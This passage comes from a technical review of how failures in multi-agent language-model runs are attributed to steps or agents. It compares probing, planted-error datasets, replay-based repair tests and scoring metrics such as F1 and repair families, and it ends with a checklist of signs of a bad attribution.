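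Researchers in the mechanistic study tested whether models fail to recognise the labelled step or recognise it and answer wrongly. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at each step. On the generated teams' runs, the probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the labelled step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 14.3% of the time with the best prompt. The researchers also found that some attention heads, which select the earlier text to use, tended to focus on the labelled step. Strengthening the link between these heads and the ones that produce the answer raised the model's accuracy to 30.2%.

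The study concludes that the models have the information but do not express it. Another explanation is that the probe, unlike the prompted model, learned from labels on other runs. It may have picked up regularities in these teams and their annotators, such as which kinds of message tend to contain the labelled error. Even with a model of half a billion parameters, the probe reached 36.5% accuracy, which fits this explanation. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only each step's position and the agent's name would help to distinguish the two explanations.

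### Recovery of planted errors

Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 dataset, contains 12,326 failed runs produced this way. Each run repeats the beginning of a successful run exactly, up to a single planted error, after which the agents continue. The dataset includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure.

Each run therefore has one known cause by construction, so a high score does not show that a method can handle several causes. Even that one cause is uncertain if the restarted agents might have failed without the planted error, as is also true of the runs that AgenTracer corrupts.

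Methods score much higher on planted errors than on natural ones. On 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, which has planted errors, *DeFA* reports 80.3% for its own method and about 70% for a plain prompt. The same kind of prompt found only 15 to 18% of the labelled steps in Who&When, where the errors are natural. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on *Who&When Pro* after training on other runs from that dataset. Part of the difference arises because the *Who&When Pro* runs are short, averaging 7.5 steps, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

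The planted errors also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a classifier that sees only one step's reasoning at a time. It picked the planted error in 95 to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record reasoning, which supply 57% of the dataset's text runs. In one of these systems, planting an error removed all the reasoning from later steps, so the last step with any reasoning was the planted error in 99.7% of runs. GPT-4.1, reading those runs normally, was right in 58.8% of them. A method trained on such data can score well by recognising signs of tampering that natural failures do not contain.

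In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted several errors at once. Their 9,533 failed runs contain 24,843 errors, about 2.6 per run. A plan listed the agents to corrupt and the type of error for each. A language model followed the plan by either misleading an agent before it acted or replacing the agent's response. If the run failed, they used the whole plan as its label.

Kong and colleagues did not test whether each error was necessary for the run to fail. Suppose a plan makes a solver miscalculate, a reviewer skip a check and a third agent repeat itself. The run may fail because the reviewer missed the miscalculation, while the repetition did no harm, but the label treats all three errors alike. Three experts agreed closely with the labels on a sample of 100 runs (a kappa of 0.81), but they judged the type of error, not whether the run would have succeeded without it.

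Many planted errors probably do no harm. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the software around agents, planted 3,868 single faults in 297 successful runs and replayed them. Only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail, with rates ranging from 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop to 0.4% for shortening the agent's context. Planting two faults together caused failure in 81.0% of cases, more than either fault alone. This does not show that the faults did harm only in combination, because two independent faults that each caused failure in half of the runs would together cause it in 75%.

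Repeating each Aegis run with one planted error left out at a time could identify the necessary errors, and would take 24,843 reruns. An error is necessary if the run succeeds without it. If a run still fails whichever error is left out, it may have redundant causes, and finding them would require leaving out several errors together. Most plans are short enough to test every combination of errors, which would produce a large dataset with known repair families.

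Training on planted errors has helped little with natural ones in at least one case. Kong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Aegis, a set of runs with planted errors. The model's F1 score for naming the faulty agents rose from 36% to 77% on Aegis's own test runs, but only from 50% to 51% on Who&When, where the errors are natural.

### Success after repair

A repair test needs no label and can accept several answers for the same run, but it still requires comparison with a replay of the original step.

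An attribution that names several errors requires more than one comparison. Suppose someone claims that a run failed because of three errors, all of which need correcting. The investigator should replay the run unmodified, with all three corrections, and with each correction left out in turn. Repeating each of these five versions ten times takes 50 replays. If the run still succeeds without one of the corrections, that correction was unnecessary. If it succeeds only with all three, and adding a correction never turns a success into a failure, the three corrections form a minimal repair set.

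A claimed repair family can be tested further, because it predicts the result of every combination of corrections. For the double payment, {{2}, {5}} predicts that either correction alone will prevent the second payment. The investigator can check the prediction for a combination that was not used to construct the family. Shares of responsibility are harder to test this way, because runs that need different repairs can have the same shares.

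Replay can also help a model choose which step to blame, but labelled datasets may understate the benefit. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system to check its candidate steps, the model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. If either of two corrections would make a failed run succeed, replay will support both, but the dataset counts only one as right.

Some researchers test whether attributions help agents on later tasks. *DeFA* fed diagnoses of failed runs into Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions. The agents' accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful, but weaker evidence that they named the right step. For example, an instruction to check units helps an agent whether the diagnosis placed the unit error at step 8 or step 12.

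### Scoring a run with two causes

The grant application succeeds only if the agent corrects both the registration number at step 3 and the certificate at step 7. Suppose that a benchmark records step 3 as the label, and that single-step accuracy considers only the earliest step in each answer. Precision is the share of the named steps that were true causes, and recall is the share of the true causes that the answer names. The F1 score combines them:

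F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table scores five possible answers. Step 5 is a harmless step.

| Answer | Single-step accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact repair family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct step 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct steps 3 and 7 together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct either step 3 or step 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
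| Correct steps 3, 5 and 7 together | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under single-step accuracy, an answer that overlooks the certificate gets full marks, while an equally incomplete answer that names only the certificate gets none. Precision and recall give these two answers the same score, and give a higher score to an answer that names both causes. But they cannot distinguish advice to correct both causes from advice to correct either one, and a developer who corrected only one would see the portal reject the application again.

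Only the exact repair family measure identifies the fully correct answer, but it gives zero both to a useful answer with one unnecessary correction and to an answer that would not work at all. A more gradual measure is the share of combinations whose result an answer predicts correctly. Steps 3, 5 and 7 have eight combinations of corrections, and the five answers in the table correctly predict the results of 6, 6, 8, 4 and 7 of them. "Correct either" now comes last, which reflects how misleading it is. Predicting that every combination fails would also get six right, so this measure needs a baseline.

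Rankings have the same problem. On 85 short runs from the dataset by Chen and colleagues, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the labelled step first in 35.7% of runs and in the top five in 78.0%. Random choice found the step in about one run in eight, so five random choices would find it in roughly 60% of runs. A top-five score therefore means little when a run has only about eight steps.

### Signs of a bad attribution

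- The attribution names a step but does not propose a correction that the agent could have made with the information it had.
- The agents repaired the named error before the failure, and nobody has explained how it still affected the outcome.
- The corrected run succeeds no more often than a replay of the original step.
- The correction gives the agent part of the answer, such as the address of the right page.
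- The run contains several attempts or several root errors, but the investigator tested only one correction at a time.
- The attribution changes when the same method reads the log again, or when the investigator chooses a different continuation rule.
- Shares of responsibility appear without the list of errors they divide or an explanation of what replaced each error.
- The only evidence for the method is its accuracy on runs with one planted error.
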